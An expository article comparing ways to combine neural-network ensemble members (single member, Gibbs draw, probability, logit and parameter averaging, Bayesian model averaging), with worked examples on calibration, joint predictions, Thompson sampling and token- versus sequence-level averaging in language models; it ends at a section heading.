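# How ensemble members are combined into one predictive distribution: a single member, an average and posterior weighting compared

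## Networks, ensembles and the ways to predict with them

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of models that perform the same task and whose outputs are merged into one answer. An ensemble of neural networks is usually small, often five networks of identical design that differ only in the random numbers used in training. People build ensembles because the merged answer tends to be more accurate than a single network's, and because disagreement among the networks gives some indication of how far to trust it. The size of both benefits depends on the merging rule. One can use only one network, average them all, or give some more weight than others. For the same networks and input, these rules can produce different answers, or the same answer with very different confidence.

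### From scores to probabilities

Most of the research concerns classifiers, networks that assign an input to one of K classes. For an input x, such as a photograph, the network computes one real number per class. These numbers are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$. They can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a final step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

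The exponential makes every number positive, and the division makes them sum to 1. Logits of (2.89, 0, 0) for classes A, B and C become probabilities of (0.90, 0.05, 0.05). Adding 10 to all three logits does not change the probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. These probabilities are the network's predictive distribution. The largest is the network's confidence, and its class is the network's answer.

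Confidence in this sense can easily change while the answer stays the same. Halving the three logits makes the probabilities (0.68, 0.16, 0.16), which is still a vote for A. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents dividing all logits by a constant (temperature scaling) as a simple fix for networks whose confidence doesn't match their accuracy. A softmax output of 90% doesn't prove that the network is right nine times in ten, so one has to check its predictions against outcomes.

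### Why equally good networks disagree

The parameters of a network are the numbers inside it, often millions of them. Training starts from random parameters and adjusts them step by step, on small random batches of examples, to reduce the error on the training data. Many different settings of the parameters fit those data about equally well, and the one that training reaches depends on the starting point and on the order of the batches. The training data constrain what the network does on the training examples, and leave it a good deal of freedom elsewhere. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) states the condition more exactly: two models trained on the very same dataset can disagree if the training is random and the model class is not convex. (A class is convex if averaging the outputs of any two of its models always gives another model in the class. Neural networks of a fixed design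 do not have this property.)

In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) trained networks from different starts on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The networks reached similar accuracy, but their parameter vectors were almost at right angles to each other and they disagreed on the labels of many test images. Snapshots from a single training run were much more alike.

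The largest experiment of this kind is by Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, who trained the same network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. Mean accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points. Yet one test image got the right label from only 36.2% of the networks, and another from 60.7%. How can the total be so steady when single images flip like this? Jordan found that, across runs, errors on different images are close to independent, as if each image had its own biased coin. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that get image i wrong, independence implies that the variance of accuracy on n test images is

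$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

The formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points for these networks, and the measured value was 0.149. The flips cancel out over ten thousand images, so overall accuracy barely reflects them.

Disagreement between networks varies widely with the task. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 networks on medical images, in groups of 50 that differed only in the random initialization of the last layer. In the main experiments, all but two of the networks were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best of their group. The share of images on which a group was not unanimous ranged from 1.2% (blood cells, with one network design) to 50% (breast ultrasound, with another). In *Measuring and Mitigating Local Instability in Deep Neural Networks*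 (2023), text classifiers from 50 training runs gave the request "start house cleanup" seven different labels, and the probability they assigned to the correct label ranged from 0.002 to 0.97.

The random start is only one source of this variation. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source in each pool: the initial parameters, the order of the data, or the dropout pattern (dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training). On CIFAR-10, with the smallest batches, mean accuracy was between 86.6% and 86.8% in all three cases. Varying the initial parameters often produced more disagreement than varying either of the other two.

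### The posterior, and where members come from

If many settings of the parameters fit the data, one response is to treat the parameters as an unknown quantity and put a probability distribution on them. Write θ for the parameters and D for the training data, made up of inputs $x_n$ with labels $y_n$. A prior $p(\theta)$ expresses what one believes about the parameters before seeing any data. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior:

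$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta)\prod_{n} p(y_n \mid x_n, \theta)$$

A setting of the parameters has high posterior probability if it was plausible beforehand and gives high probability to the labels in the training data. The probability of the labels is a product with one factor per training example, so posterior probability tends to concentrate on very few candidate settings as data accumulate.

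Nobody can compute this distribution exactly for a large network, so in practice one uses a finite number of networks, the members of the ensemble, with parameters $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$. The simplest way to get them is to train M times from separate random starts, which gives a deep ensemble. According to *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024), such members reliably settle in different basins, which are separate low regions of the training loss. Another method is a sampling chain (Markov chain Monte Carlo), a random walk through parameter space that spends time in each region in proportion to the region's posterior probability. The networks saved along the walk are the members. A third method, variational approximation, takes a simple family of distributions, such as those with a bell curve for each parameter, finds the one closest to the posterior, and draws members from that distribution.

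These methods do not give interchangeable members. Fort and colleagues fitted simple distributions around one trained network and drew new networks from them. The draws made predictions much like those of the original network, while networks trained from new random starts were more varied at comparable accuracy. However, a deep ensemble is not a sample from the posterior of any prior chosen in advance, because independent training does not make the share of members in a region match that region's posterior probability. Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) point out in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* that, although the formula is the same, averaging M posterior samples estimates an integral over all possible networks, whereas averaging a deep ensemble gives the exact average over its M networks.

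### Scoring a prediction

Suppose there are N test inputs. For input i, $p_i(k)$ is the probability assigned to class k, $\hat y_i$ is the predicted class, $y_i$ is the true class, and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

- Accuracy is the share of right answers, $\frac1N\sum_i \mathbf 1[\hat y_i = y_i]$. Seven right out of ten is 0.7.
- Log loss is $-\frac1N\sum_i \ln p_i(y_i)$, and lower is better. The forecast (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) costs 0.105 if the truth is A and 3.00 if it is B.
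- The Brier score is the squared distance from the truth, $\frac1N\sum_i\sum_k (p_i(k)-\mathbf 1[y_i=k])^2$, and again lower is better. The same forecast scores 0.015 if the truth is A and 1.715 if it is B.
- Calibration means that stated confidence matches the frequency of being right: $P(\hat y = y \mid \text{confidence}=c)=c$ for every c. Of the answers given with 70% confidence, 70% should be right.
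- Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from calibration. One sorts the predictions into B bins by confidence and takes $\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\rvert$, where $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin b and the other two terms are the bin's accuracy and mean confidence. If every prediction falls in one bin, with 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, the ECE is 0.2.

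Conventions for the Brier score differ. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, divides it by the number of classes, which changes the scale but does not affect comparisons on the same task. Log loss and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score only by giving the true probabilities. Accuracy lacks this property because it depends only on which class gets the highest probability. For confident mistakes, log loss grows without limit as the probability of the true class goes to zero, while the undivided Brier score never exceeds 2.

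ECE needs more care than the other measures because its value depends on the binning. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) divides nine predictions among five equal bins, two of which are empty. The other three hold two, four and three predictions, with gaps between accuracy and confidence of 0.045, 0.0625 and 0.2, so the ECE is (2 × 0.045 + 4 × 0.0625 + 3 × 0.2)/9, or about 0.104. With ten bins, the ECE of the same predictions rises to about 0.18 (if a confidence on a boundary goes to the lower bin). Having so few predictions exaggerates the effect. *Beyond ECE* (2026) gives 15 bins as the usual number. A classifier can also have a low ECE without being useful. In another of Pavlovic's examples, seven animals in ten are cats, and a model that always answers "cat" with 70% confidence has an ECE of zero.

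Accuracy and calibration can move in opposite directions. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that miscalibration had worsened in modern networks while their classification error fell. A comparison of merging rules that measures only accuracy can therefore miss much of their effect.

### The predictors

Each member $m$ has a weight $w_m \ge 0$, its share in the ensemble, and the weights sum to 1. The main predictors are as follows.

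- Fixed member: choose one member j once and use it for every input, so that the prediction is $p(y \mid x,\theta_j)$.
- Fresh draw: for each new input, draw a member J at random, with probability $w_m$ for member m, and predict $p(y \mid x,\theta_J)$. In the Bayesian case the chances are posterior probabilities. The literature also calls this a Gibbs predictor.
- Probability average: $\sum_m w_m\,p(y \mid x,\theta_m)$. With every weight equal to 1/M this is the equal-weight ensemble.
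- Parameter average: build a single network from the mean parameters $\bar\theta=\frac1M\sum_m\theta_m$ and predict $p(y \mid x,\bar\theta)$.
- Posterior-weighted average: $\int p(y \mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta \mid D)\,d\theta$, also known as Bayesian model averaging. For a finite list of candidate networks it is the probability average with $w_m$ proportional to $p(\theta_m)\,p(D \mid \theta_m)$.

If the M ensemble members are draws from the posterior, each should get weight 1/M, because probable networks already turn up more often among the draws. Multiplying by the posterior probability as well, as one formula in Valdenegro-Toro's notes does, counts that probability twice.

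Take three members and one input that could belong to class A, B or C.

| | A | B | C | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | A |
| Member 2 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | B |
| Member 3 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | B |
| Equal-weight average | 0.533 | 0.400 | 0.067 | A |
| Average with weights 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.08 | B |

The equal-weight average picks A although two of the three members prefer B, because member 1 is far more confident than the others. A majority vote, which counts only each member's top class, picks B. So does the average with weights 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, because it gives member 1 little weight. A single fixed member gives A at 90% confidence, B at 55% or B at 60%, depending on the member. The parameter average's prediction cannot be calculated from the table. It requires building the network with the mean parameters and running it on the input, and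 the output may not resemble any row above.

The phrase "averaged model" is ambiguous. It can mean the average of the members' probabilities or the network built from their average parameters. Averaging probabilities means keeping all M networks and running each on every input, while averaging parameters leaves only one network to run. Parameter averaging is usually called "weight averaging", which adds to the confusion because "weights" here means the parameters, not the members' shares in the combined prediction.

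"Posterior-weighted" is also ambiguous, because posterior probabilities can be used either to weight models in an average or to draw one model at random. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, distinguish predicting with a given single model, with the average over the posterior, and with a model sampled anew from the posterior for each prediction. Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, likewise distinguish the Gibbs classifier, which draws one model per input, from the weighted ensemble.

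A fresh draw and the probability average are easy to confuse because the mean of the probabilities from many fresh draws converges to the probability average. A single draw can still be far from that average. If the three members above are equally likely to be drawn, a fresh draw predicts A one time in three, always with 90% confidence, and B the other two times, with 55% or 60% confidence. The equal-weight average predicts A every time, with 53% confidence.

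## Predicting with one member

Using one member takes the least computation, since each prediction requires running only one network. A fixed member always gives the same answer for the same photograph. If a member is drawn anew for each prediction, two predictions for the same photograph can differ. They differ four times in nine if the three members in the earlier example are equally likely.

A fixed member can be whichever network someone trained, the one with the best validation accuracy, or the one with the highest posterior probability. Choosing by accuracy gains little if the candidates differ only in their random seed. Given the near-independent errors that Jordan found, the best score in a batch of seeds is mostly luck with those test images.

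If the fixed member is picked at random, with the same probabilities as the fresh draw, the two predictors have the same expected loss on any one input. The results below on the expected loss of a fresh draw therefore also hold for this fixed member. The two predictors differ in how their errors cluster. On an image that a third of the members get right, a fixed member is right every time or never, while a fresh draw is right a third of the time.

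### The same labels with different probabilities attached

A fresh draw is closer to the probability average than it looks. Draw a member J, with probability $w_m$ for member m, and then draw a label from that member's predictive distribution instead of taking its top class. The probability of label k is

$$P(\text{label}=k)=\sum_m P(J=m)\,P(\text{label}=k\mid J=m)=\sum_m w_m\,p(k\mid x,\theta_m)$$

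which is exactly the probability average. In the example, A comes up with probability (0.90 + 0.40 + 0.30)/3 = 0.533. Somebody who sees only the labels, one for each of many unrelated inputs, cannot tell whether they came from the average or from a series of fresh draws. The second random step is essential here. If the system outputs the drawn member's top class, A comes up only one time in three.

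The two predictors still report different probabilities for any one input. Because the loss depends on the reported probability, their losses also differ, as do the decisions of anyone who uses the confidence to choose cases for human review. Another difference, discussed later in this section, appears only when several predictions must be consistent with each other.

### The price in squared error

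Let $f_m$ be member m's prediction of some number y, and let $\bar f=\sum_m w_m f_m$ be the average prediction. Then

$$\sum_m w_m (f_m-y)^2=(\bar f-y)^2+\sum_m w_m (f_m-\bar f)^2$$

Squaring $f_m-y=(f_m-\bar f)+(\bar f-y)$ and averaging over the members with weights $w_m$ gives the cross term $2(\bar f-y)\sum_m w_m(f_m-\bar f)$, which is zero because weighted deviations from the weighted mean sum to zero. The average's squared error is therefore the members' mean squared error minus their spread. This holds for any members, however bad they are.

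The identity also applies to the Brier score when summed over classes. If the true class in the example is A, the three members score 0.015, 0.665 and 0.860, with a mean of 0.513, and the equal-weight average scores 0.382. If the true class is B, the members' mean is 0.780 and the average scores 0.649. The gain is 0.131 in both cases because the members' spread does not depend on the true class. One can therefore calculate, without labels, how much using one member instead of the average is expected to raise the Brier score.

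The comparison is with the mean member, not the best one. Member 1 easily beats the average if the truth is A, and members 2 and 3 both beat it if the truth is B. Anyone who knew which member to trust on this input should use that member, but usually nobody knows.

### When the truth is one more draw from the posterior

The identity does not determine how large the spread is compared with the error. Bayesian theory gives a definite answer under the strong assumption that the true parameters were drawn from the prior, the data were generated with them, and the members are draws from the exact posterior. Given the data, the true parameters and a member are then independent draws from the same distribution. *Overlap matrix concentration in optimal Bayesian inference* (2019) gives a short proof: drawing the true parameters first and then the data produces the same joint distribution as drawing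 the data first and then the true parameters from their posterior. Physicists call this exchange the Nishimori identity.

Let V be the posterior variance of the prediction for some input. The posterior mean misses the truth by V on average, in squared error. A fresh draw $f_J$ misses the true value $f^*$ by

$$E(f^*-f_J)^2=\mathrm{Var}(f^*)+\mathrm{Var}(f_J)=2V$$

because the two have the same mean and are independent. The fresh draw has twice the error of the posterior mean.

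The doubling applies only to the excess error, the part above the noise in the outcomes. If the noise has variance Δ, both predictors' errors include Δ, and *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) gives the relation as $\varepsilon^{\text{Gibbs}}-\Delta=2(\varepsilon^{\text{opt}}-\Delta)$. With Δ = 0.04 and V = 0.01, the total error is 0.06 for one draw and 0.05 for the posterior average, so using one draw raises the total error by 20%. By the same reasoning, an average of M independent posterior draws has an excess error of V(1 + 1/M), which is 1.2V for five draws compared with 2V for one.

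Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, use the factor of two to estimate the posterior mean's error. Their networks learn from the noisy outputs of a "teacher" network drawn at random from a known prior, so the assumption holds by construction. Measuring the error directly would require many posterior samples for each dataset, at roughly 100 seconds of GPU time per sample, so they take one sample, measure its error against the teacher, and halve it.

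Real data do not come from a network drawn from the prior, so the ratio can be any value from one upwards. If the posterior has concentrated tightly around a wrong function, it has almost no spread, and a single draw predicts about as well as the average even though both are wrong. A small gap between one member and the average is therefore poor evidence that the member is good.

### The price in wrong answers

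People often judge classifiers only by how many mistakes they make. The classic comparison is *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning* (Haussler, Kearns and Schapire, 1994). Its learner predicts labels of 0 or 1 that follow an unknown rule without noise. The rule is drawn from a prior that the learner knows. After some examples, the posterior is the prior restricted to the rules that fit every label so far. The Bayes algorithm predicts the label with more posterior probability, and the Gibbs algorithm picks one of the remaining rules at random, according to the posterior, and follows it.

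Let p be the posterior probability that the next label is 1. The Bayes algorithm errs with probability min(p, 1 − p). The Gibbs algorithm errs when its rule disagrees with the true rule. Both rules are draws from the posterior, so this happens with probability 2p(1 − p).

| p | Bayes algorithm's error | Gibbs algorithm's error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 1.4 |
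| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0198 | 1.98 |

The product p(1 − p) is the smaller of the two probabilities times the larger, and the larger lies between ½ and 1. Averaging over the possible rules, Haussler and colleagues get

$$\text{Bayes error}\;\le\;\text{Gibbs error}\;\le\;2\times\text{Bayes error}$$

The ratio of Gibbs error to Bayes error is close to two where the posterior is nearly certain, and both errors are small there. It may be lower for a typical problem. *Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves Using Bayesian, Statistical Physics and VC Dimension Methods*, by Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, analyses linear classifiers through the origin in d dimensions, with the inputs and the true classifier both uniform on a sphere. When d is large and the number of examples m is much larger than d, the Bayes error is about 0.44d/m and the Gibbs error about 0.62d/m, a ratio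 of √2. The calculation relies on assumptions standard in statistical mechanics.

The Gibbs bound covers a random draw from the posterior, but not the member with the highest posterior probability, which can do quite badly according to the 1994 paper. Suppose that one rule has posterior probability 0.1, while ninety others have 0.01 each and all give the opposite label to the next input. The most probable rule is wrong on that input with probability 0.9, a random draw with probability 0.18, and the majority with probability 0.1. The bound therefore does not apply when people keep one network because it is the most probable.

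Besides requiring less computation, a single draw has the advantage of always belonging to the model class. The majority vote over many rules may not correspond to any rule in the class, which Haussler and colleagues regard as a philosophical drawback and potentially a practical one.

The first half of the inequality can fail when the prior is wrong. Suppose the correct label has only 40% of the posterior probability on every input, which could not go on for long with a correct prior but can with a wrong one. The majority is then wrong every time, while a fresh draw is wrong only 60% of the time. When the learner's prior differs from nature's, Haussler and colleagues still bound both error rates by a constant times the expected number of bits that the learner gains from the next label. The constant is 1 for the Bayes algorithm and ln 2, about 0.69, for the Gibbs algorithm, so the guarantee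 is slightly better for the single draw.

Another factor-of-two bound runs in the opposite direction, with the majority vote's error at most twice the Gibbs error. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) proves it in two lines. Whenever the weighted majority is wrong, at least half of the weight is on members that are wrong, so a randomly drawn member errs with probability at least ½ on that input. The proof needs no assumption about the prior or the truth. The bound is useful for converting a guarantee for the Gibbs predictor into one for the vote. Hauptvogel and Igel describe this use in PAC-Bayesian theory, which derives guarantees on new data from error rates on a sample. The bound is far too loose to describe how ensembles typically perform, since a vote usually makes fewer mistakes than its average member.

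### The price in log loss

Under log loss, too, the average's loss is never higher than the members' mean loss, because the negative logarithm is convex. In the example, if the truth is A, the members' mean loss is 0.742 and the average's loss is 0.629. If the truth is B, the losses are 1.368 and 0.916.

The gap between the members' mean loss and the average's loss is close to a spread when the members roughly agree, though for squared error it was exactly one. An expansion in *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for a Nonparametrizable and Regular Case* (2009) gives the average's loss as approximately the members' mean loss minus half the posterior variance of the log probability. For truth A in the example, half the variance is 0.108 and the gap is 0.113. For truth B, the members disagree much more, and half the variance is 0.663 while the gap is 0.452.

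Watanabe (2007), in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation*, calculated the size of the gap for large training sets. He distinguishes regular models from singular ones. In a regular model, different parameters always give different predictive distributions, and the data constrain every direction in parameter space. Almost all neural networks are singular; for instance, swapping two hidden units doesn't change what the network computes. With n training examples and an ordinary posterior, the excess log loss over the true distribution is approximately as follows.

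| Model | Posterior-weighted average | Fresh draw |
|---|---|---|
| Regular, d parameters | d/2n | d/n |
| Singular | λ/n | (λ + ν)/n |

λ and ν depend on the model, the prior and the true distribution. λ describes how much of the prior's probability lies close to the truth, and ν/n is the half-variance just described, averaged over new examples. In a regular model both equal d/2, so a fresh draw again loses twice as much as the average. With d = 10 parameters and n = 1,000 examples, the average loses 0.005 nats and a fresh draw loses 0.01 (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). In a singular model λ and ν generally differ, so the ratio of the two losses, 1 + ν/λ, need not be two.

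Watanabe also shows that the expected gap between the two predictors is the same on the training data as on new data, to this order of approximation, so one can estimate how much accuracy a single draw loses without a test set. The figures in the table assume that some setting of the parameters reproduces the true distribution, and they are limits for a model of fixed size as the data grow. People rarely train large networks in that regime, so I would not read precise numbers for a modern network off this table.

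A single member can have a much higher test loss than an average. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 after replacing every label with a random one. Such labels can't be predicted from the images, so the best possible test loss is ln 10, or 2.303 nats. When the networks were just wide enough to memorise the training labels, single networks from ordinary training had a mean test loss of 8.659 nats. They made confident errors, which differed from network to network. An average over 80 networks, ten from each of eight sampling chains, had a loss of 2.303 nats. Part of the difference may come from the training rather than the averaging, because the sampling chains add random noise to every step and assume an explicit prior, and the ordinary training did neither.

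### Several predictions that belong together

Everything so far concerns one prediction at a time. Suppose two coins look the same, but one has a 0.9 chance of heads and the other has a 0.1 chance. Somebody picks one at random and flips it twice. The probability of two heads is 0.81 with the first coin and 0.01 with the second. Each coin is equally likely to be picked, so the overall probability is 0.41. But the averaged probability of heads on each flip is 0.5, and multiplying the averages for the two flips gives 0.25.

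| Method | Two heads | One of each | Two tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw one coin and keep it for both flips | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Draw a coin anew for each flip | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Average the probabilities and multiply | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The flips are independent for anybody who knows which coin it is. They are dependent for everybody else, because the first flip is evidence about the coin. For two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ and an ensemble of M members, the right calculation is

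$$\sum_m w_m\,p(y_1\mid x_1,\theta_m)\,p(y_2\mid x_2,\theta_m)$$

The average of the products of the members' probabilities exceeds the product of the two averages by the covariance of those probabilities. In the coin example the covariance is 0.16, so the probability of two heads is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. For ten heads in a row, the right calculation gives 0.17, while multiplying the averages gives about 0.001.

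Drawing a member, simulating the whole list of outcomes with it, and then repeating this with another member produces lists with the right dependence between outcomes. Drawing a new member for each outcome does not, although each outcome still has the right frequency. But someone who draws the 0.9 coin and never redraws will put the probability of two heads at 0.81. The figure of 0.41 comes only from repeated draws or from averaging over the whole ensemble.

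This matters whenever a decision depends on several outcomes. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a service that recommends two films and wants the customer to like at least one. There are two equally common types of customer.

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer type 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Customer type 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
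| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

A recommender that uses only the averages picks films 3 and 4, and a customer of either type dislikes both with probability 0.27 × 0.50, or about 13%. Films 1 and 2 look worse individually, but together they please almost everyone. More accurate averages in the bottom row would not show this.

Wen and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the general case. If a decision depends on τ outcomes, with rewards between 0 and 1, then acting on an approximate joint forecast lowers the expected reward by at most $\sqrt{2d_\tau}$. Here $d_\tau$ is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence of the forecast for all τ outcomes from the exact Bayesian forecast (roughly, the extra log loss from using the approximation). A divergence of 0.02 limits the reduction to 0.2. A small divergence on single outcomes is not enough for this guarantee, because the bound depends on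 the joint divergence.

### Acting on one draw

In sequential decisions, a single member can be useful in a way that an average of single-outcome probabilities cannot. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, compare a coin known to be fair with one that lands either always heads or always tails, each with probability ½. The averaged probability of heads is 0.5 for both coins. For a player who wants as many heads as possible, the second coin is much better to try first, because a single flip shows whether it always lands heads or always tails.

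If the known coin has a slight advantage, say a 51% chance of heads, a player who always chooses the coin with the higher averaged probability never flips the other one and can expect 51 heads in 100 flips. A player who flips the uncertain coin once and then keeps whichever coin is better can expect about 75.

Thompson sampling is a simple way to get most of this benefit. In each round, it draws a single member from the posterior, takes the action that would be best if that member were true, observes the result and updates the posterior. In the coin example, the drawn member is "always heads" half the time, and when it is, the player tries the uncertain coin. Once the coin's nature is known, no uncertainty remains in the posterior, so every later draw leads to the right choice. In general, the probability that the method picks an action equals the posterior probability that the action is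 the best one.

Thompson sampling evaluates all the actions in a round with the same member, then draws a new one for the next round to keep exploring. Using a different draw for each action within a round would mean comparing predictions from different possible worlds, which would lose the correlations between actions that the film example depends on. Wen and colleagues propose a version that needs only the ability to simulate outcomes from a joint forecast. They prove that, if the joint forecast is accurate, this version loses little reward compared with always choosing the best action.

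### Do real ensembles get the dependence right?

Keeping one member throughout is enough only if the members vary in the right way. *The Neural Testbed* tests this on artificial two-class problems with two-dimensional inputs, generated by small random networks. Each method trains on a limited sample and gets a score, where lower is better, equal to the divergence of its forecast from the true probabilities, both for one label at a time and for ten labels jointly.

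| Method | Accuracy | One label | Ten labels jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.793 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.792 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.793 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Variational approximation | 0.792 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Ensemble with random prior functions | 0.790 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Sampling chain | 0.796 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods score nearly the same when predicting one label at a time. When predicting ten labels jointly, the sampling chain's score is 31% below the single network's, while an ordinary deep ensemble does no better than one network. The ensemble with prior functions adds a fixed random function to each member, which keeps the members' predictions different where there are few data. This function accounts for most of the improvement when training data are scarce. The sampling chain needs orders of magnitude more computation than the other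 methods.

Osband and colleagues then let the methods choose actions in a bandit problem, where a player repeatedly picks among options and sees only the result of the chosen one. Performance correlated strongly with the joint score but not significantly with the one-label score. This is the best evidence here that the difference between the two scores matters in practice, although the problems are tiny and artificial. Osband and colleagues also tuned every method partly on the joint score, and they note that they found no gain on single labels, unlike other researchers using standard datasets.

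The pattern roughly carries over to real data. In *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022), methods that were statistically indistinguishable on single predictions differed greatly on joint ones, and their ranking on real datasets resembled their ranking on the artificial problems. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) reports better joint predictions than those of the ensembles on the same testbed, with less computation and similar performance on single labels.

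### Generating text with several members

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each token depends on those before it. A text is therefore a long list of predictions that belong together, and an ensemble of language models faces the two-coin problem at every step. Write $s_t$ for the token at position t and $s_{<t}$ for the text before it. There are two natural ways to combine the members:

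$$P_{\text{token}}(s)=\prod_t\sum_m w_m\,p_m(s_t\mid s_{<t})\qquad\qquad P_{\text{sequence}}(s)=\sum_m w_m\prod_t p_m(s_t\mid s_{<t})$$

Token-level averaging averages the members' next-token probabilities at every step, using the same weights throughout. Sequence-level averaging averages their probabilities for whole texts. Suppose two equally weighted members choose the spelling of each word independently, and one uses British spelling with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. In a text with two words that have a distinct British spelling, token-level averaging produces inconsistent spellings 50% of the time, compared with 18% for sequence-level averaging.

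A system can sample text from either the sequence-level or the token-level average by running only one member at each step. For the sequence-level average, it draws one member and generates the whole text with it. For the token-level average, it draws a new member for every token. Running one member is no longer equivalent to averaging if the system always takes the most probable token instead of sampling.

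Sequence-level averaging is equivalent to token-level averaging with weights proportional to $w_m\prod_{r<t}p_m(s_r\mid s_{<r})$. These weights change as the text grows, so members that have predicted it well so far count for more. With the coins, one head raises the weight of the 0.9 coin from 0.5 to 0.9. The next head then has probability 0.82, so the probability of two heads is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. Token-level averaging loses the dependence between tokens only when its weights are fixed.

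Which version predicts better depends on whether the same member stays right. In this example, two members each give the actual next token a probability of either 0.9 or 0.1, over ten tokens. The table shows the probability of the actual text.

| | One member right throughout | Members right in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence-level averaging | 0.17 | 0.000006 |
| Token-level averaging | 0.001 | 0.001 |

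With equal weights on M members, sequence-level averaging has a total log loss at most ln M nats above the best member's, however long the text is (1.6 nats for five members), but never below it. Token-level averaging can have a lower loss than the best member when different members predict different words well, but it has no comparable bound when one member is better throughout.

Averaging next-token probabilities in the usual way is token-level averaging, so it is easy to adopt this method without noticing. For example, *Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model with random internal variables. It runs several random passes, averages their next-token probabilities with equal weights, and computes the log loss from the average. A low loss is evidence about next-token forecasts, but it does not show whether holding one random setting for a whole passage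 would give more coherent text or a better probability for the passage.

The log probability of a whole text is a sum over its tokens, so it tends to fall with length, and a long answer can look more uncertain than a short one merely because it is long. According to *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025), Malinin and Gales proposed in 2020 to correct for this by dividing the entropy of a generated text by its length.

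The coin comparison overstates the problem in one respect, because coin tosses are independent but a language model's predictions depend on the text so far. A member that sees "colour" in the first line will probably write "favour" in the second, whichever member chose the first word. Kazemian, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Spatial Induction Heads* how well models can use earlier context in a controlled setting. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on grids of cells that evolve by a hidden random rule, with a new rule for each sequence. The best possible forecast comes from counting what followed the same local pattern earlier in the sequence and updating a posterior over rules accordingly. The trained networks came within 0.005 nats of that forecast with their parameters fixed.

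A single network can track its uncertainty about the current text by conditioning on that text, and token-level averaging preserves this ability. Averaging loses the dependence between tokens that comes from disagreements between members that the text has not yet resolved. For example, two members may favor different dates for an event that the text has not yet dated. If an answer uses the date in several calculations before stating it, switching members between tokens can make those calculations inconsistent. Using one member throughout would at least keep any error about the date the same in each calculation.

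## Averaging the members' predictions

The examples so far have merged the members' predictions by probability averaging or by majority vote. A third rule, logit averaging, takes the mean of the members' logits and then applies the softmax. Machine-learning papers often call probability averaging "soft voting". Statisticians call it linear pooling, and they call logit averaging logarithmic pooling, or log-odds pooling when the question has a yes-or-no answer. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) merges language models' forecasts using versions of linear and log-odds pooling with fitted coefficients.

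The three rules can disagree about the answer itself. *StableTTA* (2026) gives a case in which three logit vectors lead to three different classes. The same thing happens with these probabilities:

| | A | B | C | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 | C |
| Member 2 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.46 | C |
| Member 3 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.01 | B |
| Majority vote | 0 votes | 1 vote | 2 votes | C |
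| Probability average | 0.320 | 0.373 | 0.307 | B |
| Logit average | 0.433 | 0.375 | 0.192 | A |

C wins the vote, although members 1 and 2 give it only slightly more probability than A. B has the highest average probability because member 3 gives it such a high probability. No member ranks A first, but A has the highest average logit because no member gives it a very low probability.

### What a vote keeps and loses

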